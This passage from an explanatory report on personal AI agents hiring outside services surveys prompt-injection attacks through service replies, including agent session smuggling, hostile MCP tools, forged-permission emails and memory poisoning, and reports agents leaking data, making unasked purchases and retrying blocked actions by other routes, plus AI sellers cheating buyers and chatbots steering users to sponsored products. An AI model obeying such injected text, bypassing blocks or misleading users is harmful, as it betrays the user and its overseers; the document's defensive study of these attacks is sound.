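The cap should be exactly the agreed price, so that if the service adds an 18 euro fee, the payment fails and the agent has to ask the user about the extra charge. The cap won't recover the 900 euros if the service keeps them; that requires refunds or escrow. But the agent can ask the firm to accept 200 euros now and 700 when the van arrives, and lower the cap to 200 euros if the firm agrees.

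## Reading a reply that may contain instructions

The limits described so far control what a service receives, not what it sends back. A personal agent reads the reply with a language model, and any text the model reads can change what it does next. A hostile service can put instructions directly in the reply the agent asked for. Agent cards can also contain hidden instructions, and a router can add instructions to an honest company's reply on its way back.

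An outside service that the agent has contacted can pass it harmful instructions more easily than a stranger who plants them on a web page. The agent is waiting for the service's reply and intends to act on it. It has also described its task, so the service can present a harmful request as the next step of the same job. A removal firm that knows the moving date can ask for "one more document" more convincingly than an unexpected email could. Under A2A, the service can also pause the task to ask questions, read the answers and try again with different wording. A valid certificate and a signed Agent Card don't prevent this, since they confirm only that the reply comes from the service the agent chose.

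### A conversation the user never sees

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A hostile service accepts an ordinary request, uses the open session to send the agent further instructions, and then delivers the answer the user expected.

Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares, and a hostile research assistant that supplied it with market news. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them and gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer, none of which would normally appear in a consumer's chat window. In the other demonstration,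 the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" with the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares without asking the user.

Two staged examples aren't enough to estimate a success rate. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, had not seen real attackers use the technique. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A, so fixing the protocol wouldn't stop it. It could work wherever an agent trusts a partner that remembers the conversation. Unit 42 considers MCP servers less suited to the attack, because most handle each call separately and don't run an AI model. This reasoning applies less when the tool on an MCP server is another company's language model.

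Unit 42 recommends that the user confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification. It also suggests comparing every message from the service with the original task and ending the session if the conversation strays from that task. This should catch a share purchase during a request for news. It would be less effective against the clarifying questions, because a question can be relevant to the task and still be about something private.

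### How often the attacks work

*A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what hostile MCP tools can achieve. The researchers' program writes a name and description that make agents choose the tool. It then runs a test agent, analyzes where the attack failed and rewrites the tool's reply. The researchers used 95 everyday tasks in an environment with 70 servers and 527 tools. Preparing an attack cost about $3 in model fees per task and goal.

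They optimised the attacks against one model, GLM-4.6, and reused them unchanged on four others. The table shows how often an attack fully reached its goal.

| Model | Agent handed over a secret key | Agent added a hostile server to its settings | Agent failed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 65.9% | 64.3% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.1% | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 18.9% | 23.7% | 48.8% |
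| Kimi-K2 | 10.8% | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 22.0% |

The average was 74.4% for GLM-4.6 and 24.5% for the other four. The agents actually carried out the harmful steps, but in an isolated test environment. A fourth kind of attack was meant to run up the user's bill by making the agent call the tool repeatedly. It raised costs to 32.4 times normal on GLM-4.6 and an average of 2.7 times normal on the other models. A fixed limit on calls to any one service would contain that loss, whatever the reply contains.

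GPT-5 called the hostile tool in 65% to 76% of tasks, yet it never handed over the key or changed the settings. So choosing a bad service doesn't have to lead to theft if the model handles the reply well. But this result doesn't prove that GPT-5 was safe, because Li and colleagues never optimised the attacks against it, and a real attacker could.

A hostile reply can also fool one agent but do no harm because a later step catches it. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured these two stages, fooling an agent and causing harm, separately. It used 975 pairs of business tasks for the agent protocols A2A, ANP and BCS. The two versions of each task differed only in something a legitimate participant controls, such as its description of itself or a claim in its reply. In one example, a coordinator asks a payment service whether a batch of payments has been approved. The hostile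 service gets itself chosen to answer, and the agent that makes the payments then either relies on that answer or checks the records.

On A2A, the initial attack succeeded in 98% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model, and 83% to 86% of these successes changed the outcome. The most harmful replies were those in which the sender claimed an authority it didn't have, and 89% to 92% of their successes changed the outcome. On ANP, similar replies got past the first agent almost as often (89% to 97%) but led to harm in only 7% to 19% of those cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that later agents on ANP reinterpreted the claims or required evidence before relying on them. The harm was wrong approvals, bookings and records in a simulation.

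The researchers also tested a "Guard", which checks at each handover whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. For example, it can let an agent read a result as information but not treat it as permission to pay. On the finance tasks, with the model MiniMax-M3, the Guard reduced the attacks' initial success rate from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that led to harm fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying the averages suggests that harm fell from roughly 56% to 17% of attacked tasks.

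This protection reduced the share of task pairs that ran to completion from about 99.8% to 95.1%. The share was 76.7% in the worst group, false claims about a service's abilities on BCS. The hostile messages were the same with and without the Guard, so the experiment doesn't show how the Guard would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) examined hostile messages that arrive over A2A as a new task from another agent. Unlike a reply, such a message is unsolicited, but its text enters the model's context in much the same way. Han ran 900 attacks on combinations of three agent programs and five Chinese models. Each attack tried to make the agent install a small program that would send files to the attacker. The attacker obtained decoy files in 27% of runs. The model refused outright in 50% and stopped partway in 14%, and the agent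 software blocked the remaining 9%.

With the same five models, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the agent program Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code. Han attributes much of this gap to how each program labelled the incoming message. Hermes labelled the sender as untrusted, OpenClaw labelled the message only as having come over A2A, and Claude Code, which doesn't support A2A itself, added no label. In one combination of agent, model and attack, replacing the Hermes warning with neutral wording raised the success rate from 0% to 60% over 20 runs.

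### Rates for leading models

How often a leading model follows malicious instructions depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Some incoming emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Prewritten emails of this kind made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message in 0.67% of cases. When another AI rewrote the emails in response to each failure, with up to three series of 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios, the success rate rose to 96.7%.

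The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The most common trick was to include a forged earlier message from the user. The assistant was instructed to send suitable replies without asking the user, which made the attack easier. The harm in each scenario was one unauthorised email, so the figures don't measure how often such an agent would give away a lease or make a payment.

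Conversations with other agents can be dangerous too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite ConVerse, a test in which hostile agents hid their requests in plausible dialogue. Attacks on privacy succeeded in up to 88% of cases and attacks on security in up to 60%.

Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes a group of attacking agents that exchange notes as they search for wording that works. The strongest version of this attacker still got past the most robust models tested. The paper also cites a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people consistently found ways around the defences of leading models. Capable models seem especially good at working together on such attacks, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

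### Defences that rely on recognising an attack

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions by teaching it to rank instructions by source. They can also put instructions and data in separately marked channels and train the model to ignore commands in the data channel. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, was trained on examples to prefer responses that don't follow injected instructions.

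Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared SecAlign with the ordinary Llama model. Neither model sent an unauthorised email when tested on 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier challenge. But when asked to report the attacks, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of them and Llama 89.8%. Both models were also tested on emails that falsely claimed permission but contained no obvious injection. Although the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent a reply in 88.2% of cases and Llama in 54.0%. Training against familiar attacks apparently didn't teach the model to check who had given permission.

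Changing what the model reads takes fewer resources, as Hermes does with its warning. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Detectors are separate programs that check text for injections before the agent's main model reads it. Many of them need considerable data and computing power to train, according to *PVDetector* (2026).

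Detectors do poorly when an attack looks like ordinary business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one email claimed a permission the user hadn't given. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was hard because the detectors received only the email and no information about what the user had allowed. But a filter that checks a service's reply in isolation lacks the same information.

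In the A2M experiment, a small language model inspected the tools and flagged between 5% and 32.5% of the hostile ones, depending on the attack, and none of the harmless ones. At one setting, a check for unusual wording flagged more of the harmless tools (43.9%) than of the hostile ones (at most 33.4%).

The strongest evidence against these methods comes from tests in which the attacker knows which defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a simple loop in which an attacking program proposes texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the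 best ones to write the next batch.

Adaptive attacks got through most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. They succeeded over 95% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, where fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. People were just as effective in a contest with more than 500 participants, finding 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which a small removal firm may not have. But an attacker can reuse a successful text against many users of the same agent, so the cost per victim may be low.

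*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using 1,356 test cases on six multi-agent systems. Defences developed in simple settings often failed in more realistic ones, and some made the attacks more effective. The models tested were old, the largest being GPT-4o. The researchers propose keeping only the information that serves the task, instead of looking for suspicious messages.

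Adding a warning label still takes almost no effort, so an agent may as well use one. But Han's attacks weren't written to overcome the label, and the results for Spotlighting suggest that a determined attacker would get past it.

### Defences that limit what a reply can change

Another group of defences assumes that the attacker will sometimes fool a model, and limits what the fooled model can do.

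The agent can decide on its plan before it reads any reply. It might use only the user's request to write a short program that asks three removal firms for prices, sorts them and shows the user the result. A reply can change the values the program works with, but it can't add a step, such as searching the user's mailbox.

Some replies are free text that the agent has to interpret. As with agent cards, it can give this job to a quarantined model, which is a separate model without tools or access to the user's data. An injection can then corrupt only that model's output. But if that output goes back to the main model as free text, it can carry the injection with it.

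Restricting replies to typed fields closes most of this gap. A typed field accepts only a certain kind of value, such as a whole number or a date. If a quote consists of a price between 200 and 10,000 euros, a date in March and a yes or no about insurance, there are about 600,000 possible replies. That is not many more than the number of four-letter strings, so a reply has no room for a written instruction. Fixed fields stopped almost all manipulation in the travel tasks of the Firewalls experiment.

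The agent also needs to track where each value came from. Even a valid account number is dangerous if a fraudster supplied it and the agent pays money into that account. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that combines tracking with a fixed plan and a quarantined model. The main model writes the plan as a program, and special software runs it. This software labels each value with its origin and passes the label on to anything calculated from that value. Before each action, it checks the labels against a policy, which could, for example, allow the contents of the lease to go only to recipients the user has named.

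FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives each value two labels, one for how far to trust it and one for who may see it. If an agent combines two values, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. A message that includes both a firm's text and a line from the lease is therefore untrusted and confidential, and the software can refuse to send it to the firm. The language model doesn't make this decision, so a persuasive reply can't change it.

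CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while guaranteeing that its policies held. The same kind of agent without protection solved 84%. A developer also has to write policies that fit the user's life, and a missing rule leaves a gap in the protection. A fixed plan works badly when something unexpected happens. If a removal firm replies that the sofa won't fit in the lift, the program may have no step for that, and the agent has to ask the user or make a new plan.

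Li and colleagues tested flow control modelled on FIDES against their own attacks on GLM-4.6. Theft of the key fell from 65.9% to 20.6%, harmful changes to settings from 64.3% to 22.9%, and failed tasks from 92.9% to 11.1%. This is a large improvement, but far from guaranteed protection. They tested their own version rather than the original FIDES, so the remaining thefts may be due to how they wrote and enforced the rules.

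These designs have been tested less against adaptive attackers than detectors have. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that their published results mostly come from attacks chosen before the defence existed, a weakness that had also made detectors look more effective than they were. It began to fill this gap by attacking Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. *AutoDojo* (2026) used a second model to improve injections against ten defences on five target models. Attacks on many of the defences succeeded far more often than fixed tests had suggested, but some still gave protection, especially those that limit the system around the model.

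### One quote, two agents

Suppose the personal agent asks a removal firm to confirm its price. The firm replies that it is fully insured and that the move on 14 March will cost 1,450 euros. It adds that it needs a copy of the new lease to reserve a parking space for the van. In fact, the firm plans to demand 1,900 euros on the day, has no insurance and wants the lease for the personal details in it.

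A naive agent reads the whole message with the model that also controls the mailbox. The user wants the move arranged, the firm has named a missing document, and the agent can find it. It searches the mailbox and sends the firm the original PDF of the lease instead of the redacted version used for the review service. The firm now has the names, the address, the rent and the landlord's bank details. The agent then tells the user that the move will cost 1,450 euros.

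An agent with a fixed plan and typed fields handles the same reply differently:

1. Before it contacts the firm, the main model writes a plan from the user's request. The plan asks for a quote, compares it with the others and shows the user the result. It contains no step that opens the mailbox or attaches a file.
2. A quarantined model reads the reply and fills in the form: 1,450 euros, 14 March, insured. The form also has a yes-or-no field for "firm asks for something else", which the model sets to yes.
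3. Ordinary software checks that the price is a number in the permitted range and that the date is the one the user wanted. It labels all the values as coming from the firm, so they can't determine where the agent sends data or money.
4. The agent shows the quote to the user with a fixed notice that the firm has made a further request. The user can read the original message in a window that the agent's main model doesn't see.

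Even if the firm has taken complete control of the quarantined model, that model couldn't send the lease, though it could leave the further request out of the form.

The false price passes all four steps because 1,450 is a whole number in the right range, as 1,900 would be. The false "yes" about insurance passes in the same way. Typed fields keep a reply from passing instructions to the agent, but they can't ensure that its contents are true, and the user may still choose this firm because it looks cheapest.

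The notice also leaves open whether to provide proof of address, which some cities may require before they reserve a parking space. If the agent always discards such requests, the user may have nowhere to park the van.

### Relevant claims that may be false

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that in many cases an agent needs the same sentence that might deceive it. Most research instead treats prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data, which a good enough system could find and remove. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email needn't contain a hidden command, and if the claim is true, the agent should take it into account. But the claim may be false. An agent that ignores everything outsiders say about permission will be safe from this lie, though it will also ignore real approvals.

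They apply contextual integrity, the privacy theory used earlier to redact the lease, to an agent's actions. An attacker can supply a false detail about the setting, such as who is asking or who gave permission, that would make the action proper if true. An attacker can also appeal to the user's interests without falsifying those details, for example by saying an important client will leave unless the agent replies today.

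The mathematical part is short. Consider two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same message and has the same verified facts. In one, the city requires the lease and the agent should send it. In the other, the firm is lying and the agent should not. The agent can't tell the situations apart, so it must send the lease with the same probability p in both. Its chance of error is p if the firm is lying and 1 − p if the firm is honest, so

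p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. A stricter filter lowers p, which reduces the theft rate but raises the rate of blocked honest requests by the same amount. A better model or a human assistant with the same evidence would face the same tradeoff.

As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make clear, the result applies only if two such situations exist, and that depends on what the agent can check. If the agent looks up the city's parking rules and finds that nobody needs a lease, the two situations no longer look the same. A signature can show who sent a message, and the user can say whether they gave permission. The forged emails that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked because the assistant could not check whether the user had written the quoted words. An assistant with access to the user's sent mail could have searched it for those words.

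The disagreement is over how often an agent will lack such a check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this to become more common as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, because an attacker can invent any number of settings and each check covers only some of them. This seems plausible for open-ended work such as managing an inbox. For a narrow task such as collecting removal quotes, a developer can list most of the claims that matter and decide in advance how the agent should treat each one. The title's "may always" is therefore fair for agents with broad freedom, but too pessimistic for those with a narrow task and few permissions.

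### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

Even where the argument applies, it concerns how often the agent makes a mistake, not how much each mistake costs. Suppose a share q of requests like the removal firm's are fraudulent, sending the document to a fraudster costs L, and refusing an honest firm costs b. Sending it is worthwhile only if qL is less than (1 − q)b, which means

q < b / (L + b)

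Suppose refusing a request causes the user trouble worth 20 euros, and sending the complete lease to a fraudster could lose them 3,000 euros. The agent should then send the lease only if fewer than 0.7% of such requests are fraudulent. If removing names and bank details cuts the possible loss to 300 euros, the limit rises to about 6%. Redaction therefore lets the agent tolerate a fraud rate about nine times as high, although it doesn't help the agent recognise which requests are fraudulent.

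An agent that can't estimate q should ask the user, at least when the request concerns a whole document. If the question includes the firm's explanation, the agent should label it as the firm's claim, because otherwise the firm can try the same trick on the user.

Clear limits also make a model less likely to act without authorisation. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, an email thread called for one task the user had authorised and one message to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said in advance that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the others. A sentence like that is worth including in every delegation, but GPT-5.2's remaining 12% is a reason to have software enforce the limit as well.

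The software has to block every route to the same result. In Han's experiment, models that were blocked often looked for another way to do what the attacker wanted. For instance, when Hermes stopped a model from writing to a protected location, the model tried again through the command line. If a personal agent can't attach the lease to an email, it may still be able to paste the text into an A2A message or upload the file to a web form. It is safer to remove the agent's access to the lease while it deals with the removal firm, because it then can't send the lease by any route.

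Instructions in a reply can also affect an agent through its memory, because text it saves today can influence it next month. Han gave Hermes a memory left over from an earlier successful attack and then repeated the attack. It succeeded in 7 of 20 runs with one model that had previously refused every time. Labeling the memory as untrusted brought the success rate back to zero. After the move, the agent should therefore keep only the typed fields of each quote, with a note of where they came from, and delete the conversation from the memory its model reads. If the user needs the full text for a later complaint, the agent can store it in a separate archive.

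With these limits in place, the removal firm can do much less harm through its reply. It can't obtain the lease, search the mailbox or take more than the 900 euros the user has approved. But it can still win the job by quoting a price it doesn't mean to honour.

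## Checking whether the answer is right and serves the user

The personal agent needs evidence from outside the service to catch a false price or a careless review. Zhu and Cai call a result "verifiable" only if such evidence exists.

### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | Example from the house move | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| By rule | Add up the items in a quote | A correct sum of invented prices |
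| By outside record | Ask the removal firm whether it has the booking | Anything the firm doesn't record, or lies about |
| By sampling | Confirm three of ten listed prices with the firms | A rare error outside the sample |
| Hardly at all | Advice on whether to sign the lease | Almost everything |

Ordinary software can apply a rule to every result using very little computing power. It can recalculate a total, run tests on code, or search the lease for each sentence quoted in a review, which immediately exposes invented clauses. But a rule covers only what its author thought of, so code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

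An outside record shows what happened even if the service reports something else. In the Wajo experiment, Olieslagers and colleagues graded errands from the simulated businesses' own records and mailboxes. They checked for the right booking in the right name and for anything else the assistant had changed. A personal agent should check for both, because a booking service can make the correct booking and add insurance that nobody ordered. Real firms won't open their records, so the agent has to ask them what their records show. It should get the firm's phone number or address from an independent source, because a fraudster could answer at the contact given in a false confirmation.

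Sampling suits work with many similar parts. Suppose a service assesses 40 clauses of the lease and gets four wrong. If someone competent checks eight at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 61%. If only one assessment is wrong, the chance is 20%. The agent should therefore have someone check all the clauses that could cost the user most, and sample only the rest.

### Advice and credence goods

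Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even afterwards. A patient who recovers may never know whether the treatment was necessary. Likewise, a tenant who has no dispute with the landlord never learns which clauses a lease review missed.

The seller of a credence good can cheat in three ways. It can provide too little (undertreatment), provide more than the buyer needs (overtreatment), or bill for work it didn't do (overcharging). A lease-review company could skim the document, recommend an unnecessary consultation, or charge for a lawyer's check that never happened.

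In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of such a market. Four sellers competed for four buyers, and only the sellers knew whether each buyer had a small or a big problem. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while a full treatment cost 6 and fixed both kinds. Buyers paid whether or not the treatment worked and earned 10 if it did. They could also stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

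In single rounds without rules, sellers with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Buyers stayed away, and the market collapsed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an earlier experiment by Erlei, found much the same.

Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most buyers entered the market, but the fraud continued. The undertreatment rate was 99.8% when buyers couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds and 86.7% when they could. In a comparable experiment with people, the rates were 73% and 64%. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received reduced undertreatment by human sellers to 53% but made no difference to the AI sellers.

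The AI buyers paid attention to prices but ignored the sellers' profits. If the cheap treatment sells for 3 and the full one for 7, the seller earns 1 on either and has no reason to recommend the wrong one, provided the buyer can see which was delivered. If the prices are 4 and 7, the seller earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the full one, so it gains by recommending the cheap one. A personal agent can consider a service's incentives in the same way. For example, a reviewer that earns nothing from further legal advice has less reason to recommend it, though a reviewer paid a flat fee still gains by skimming.

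Two changes reduced undertreatment. A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the problem made undertreatment impossible, and all buyers took part, although sellers still overcharged. Instructing sellers to care about fairness or about both sides' total earnings cut undertreatment to between 2% and 6% in the repeated markets without rules. But a personal agent can't see an outside service's instructions, and liability requires someone to prove that the review was bad.

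The experiment used one model and told it to find a strategy for a game, which may have encouraged selfish play, so it is weak evidence about how often commercial services cheat. It does show that a seller's advice may be dishonest even when the seller uses a well-known model.

### True statements and a biased selection

A service can also favor its sponsors without saying anything false. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

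| How participants chose | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The chatbots, which ran on five leading models of the time, rarely made false claims. Adding caveats about unsponsored books and describing them flatly best predicted success. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

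Participants in every group were also about equally likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so a user's satisfaction is no evidence that a recommendation was impartial. However, books are a matter of taste, and it may be harder to steer a user towards an overpriced removal van.

A service can steer a user through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better on a third feature, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends B, even if the user cares most about the third feature.

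In 40 simulated cases, such one-sided questions raised the rate at which sponsored products were chosen from 40% to 70%. An AI judge examined 20 of the answers and found all of them consistent with the conversation, including five that were clearly worse for the simulated user. The judge detected the problem only when it assessed whether the questions had covered the important tradeoffs. A milder instruction that only mentioned the platform would profit had no effect. The test was small and the harmful questions were deliberate, so it shows that the method works but not that any company uses it. An agent can protect the user by stating all the user's criteria before the service asks anything.

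The agent can also ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models acting as a travel site's assistant. The site's instructions named sponsoring airlines, whose flights cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases on average, but in 1.0% when the user asked for the table first. For two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero.

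A table helps only if it contains the better option. In those tests, the models were always given both flights. A table of lenders is also little use to someone who shouldn't borrow. When the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, the ten open models promoted them to a user in financial distress in 95.8% of cases.

To estimate what a comparison site leaves out, the agent can get a second list. If two lists of n₁ and n₂ firms have m in common, and each was compiled independently, the total number of firms is roughly

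N = n₁n₂ / m

One list has eight firms, the other has ten, and five are on both, so the estimated total is 16. The lists contain 13 different firms between them, so about three are missing. If both sites exclude firms that pay no commission, the estimate will be too low. The agent can test for that by searching both sites for one or two cheap local firms it already knows.

Advertising is still uncommon in the tools that agents use. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101,363 open MCP endpoints in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 0.57%. This is a lower bound, because another 159,724 endpoints required a login. Few of the ads were easy to recognise. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried a sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. A standard list for blocking web ads matched only 4.5% of them.

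Many of the tools returned different ads when the researchers changed the subject or said they intended to buy. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP attach a label to each ad stating who the advertiser is, why the ad was selected and where its link leads. Such labels could help an agent more than they helped the book buyers, because ordinary software can remove labelled ads before a model reads the list. But a dishonest operator can leave the label off.

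Disclosure also does not reveal what the service omitted. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that a consumer may never see the options an agent rejected. They argue that companies offering consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health, should owe users a legal duty of loyalty.

### How often to audit

A thorough check of a lease review may cost more than the review. The agent can instead check a random share of jobs, often enough that cheating doesn't pay. Suppose a service gains g by cheating unseen, loses F if someone catches it, and faces an audit with probability a. Its expected gain from cheating is

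(1 − a)g − aF

This is zero or less when

a ≥ g / (g + F)

If a lease-review company saves 5 euros by skipping half the document and loses 95 euros when caught, auditing 5% of jobs is enough to remove the expected profit from skipping. If it loses only 20 euros, the audit rate has to be 20%. At 15 euros per audit, that raises the average audit cost per job from 0.75 euros to 3 euros. Larger penalties therefore reduce spending on audits. The penalty can include a refund, a forfeited deposit and the loss of future business.

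The formula assumes that every audit exposes the cheating. If an audit succeeds only with probability q, the condition becomes

a ≥ g / (q(g + F))

With a 20 euro penalty and audits that catch cheating half the time, the agent has to audit 40% of jobs to deter it. If audits catch it less than 20% of the time, even auditing every job isn't enough. This makes bad advice difficult to deter, because it is hard to detect.

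For a fraudster who plans to disappear, F is close to zero, so the required rate approaches 100%. Audits also don't deter honest mistakes, but they help measure them.

The service also mustn't be able to predict which jobs the agent will audit. Software can decide at random whether to audit a job after the reply arrives, when it is too late for the service to work harder. The company behind the personal agent can audit jobs from all users who agree to it and publish the audit rate in advance.

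### Hidden test questions

An audit takes a lot of work when a person has to find the right answer. Using questions with known answers takes less, as with the trial leases used to look for hidden instructions. The agent might ask a comparison site about a firm whose price it confirmed that morning, or send a lease-review company an old lease that a lawyer has already examined. Planting a test clause in the user's actual lease is riskier, because it could change how the company reviews the clauses around it.

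The service might recognise a test from invented names, overly obvious faults, or a document it has seen before. The pattern of use may also reveal the test, such as when a client asks about a move but never books one, or when a new account sends a burst of similar questions. Services could also share records of which documents reappear.

If the service recognises half of the tests, only the other half deter it, so a required testing rate of 20% becomes 40%. To make tests hard to recognise, the agent should build them from real past jobs, changing names, dates and amounts consistently. It should send them through its usual account, with ordinary follow-up questions, and retire each one after a few uses. It needs the earlier client's permission to reuse a job, and it must still remove private details.

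### Second opinions and shared errors

If no record or known answer exists, the agent can ask a second service. Suppose each service gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If the second is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%.

| | Independent errors | Second repeats half of the first's errors |
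|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| They disagree | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When services tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Frequent agreement can therefore mean that a second opinion adds little.

AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies made them.

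Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote couldn't show which one.

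Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in newer models by asking them which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The number of independent judges that n such models are worth is roughly

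n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three models count as 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges counted as about 2.2, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

The correlation also gives the chance that two services are both wrong. If each has an error rate e, it is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e at 10% and ρ at 0.56, the result is 6%. The average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, which gives 4.8%, close to the 5% in the example.

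A service used for a second opinion needs to be accurate and to make different errors from the first. Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07), but they were wrong about a third of the time. If one of them were paired with a service that errs 10% of the time, both would be wrong in about 4.4% of cases, hardly better than with a second leading model. The two would also disagree on about 35% of questions, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

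*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) supports this with an experiment that planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Even the best of these pairs missed more than 40% of the errors. It's also doubtful that adding a small, cheap model would help, since on its own it did no better than same-model review. Song couldn't confirm that all the same-model records were unedited output, which weakens the comparison.

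Two outside services may be less independent than two named models, because two lease-review companies could both be reselling the same model. Two comparison sites may have the same owner or be paid by the same firms. The agent should look for a second source that works differently, such as a public register, the removal firm itself or an adviser at the tenants' association. People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

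The second reviewer shouldn't see the first review. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, reviewers that could read the previous conclusions simply confirmed them.

### TrustFork: when a warning doesn't change the decision

A correct second opinion helps only if the agent acts on it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested this with a benchmark called TrustFork. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator (an agent that directs others) works with four subagents. One subagent has a risky goal, such as following a planted instruction, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it decides whose advice to take and which subagent may act.

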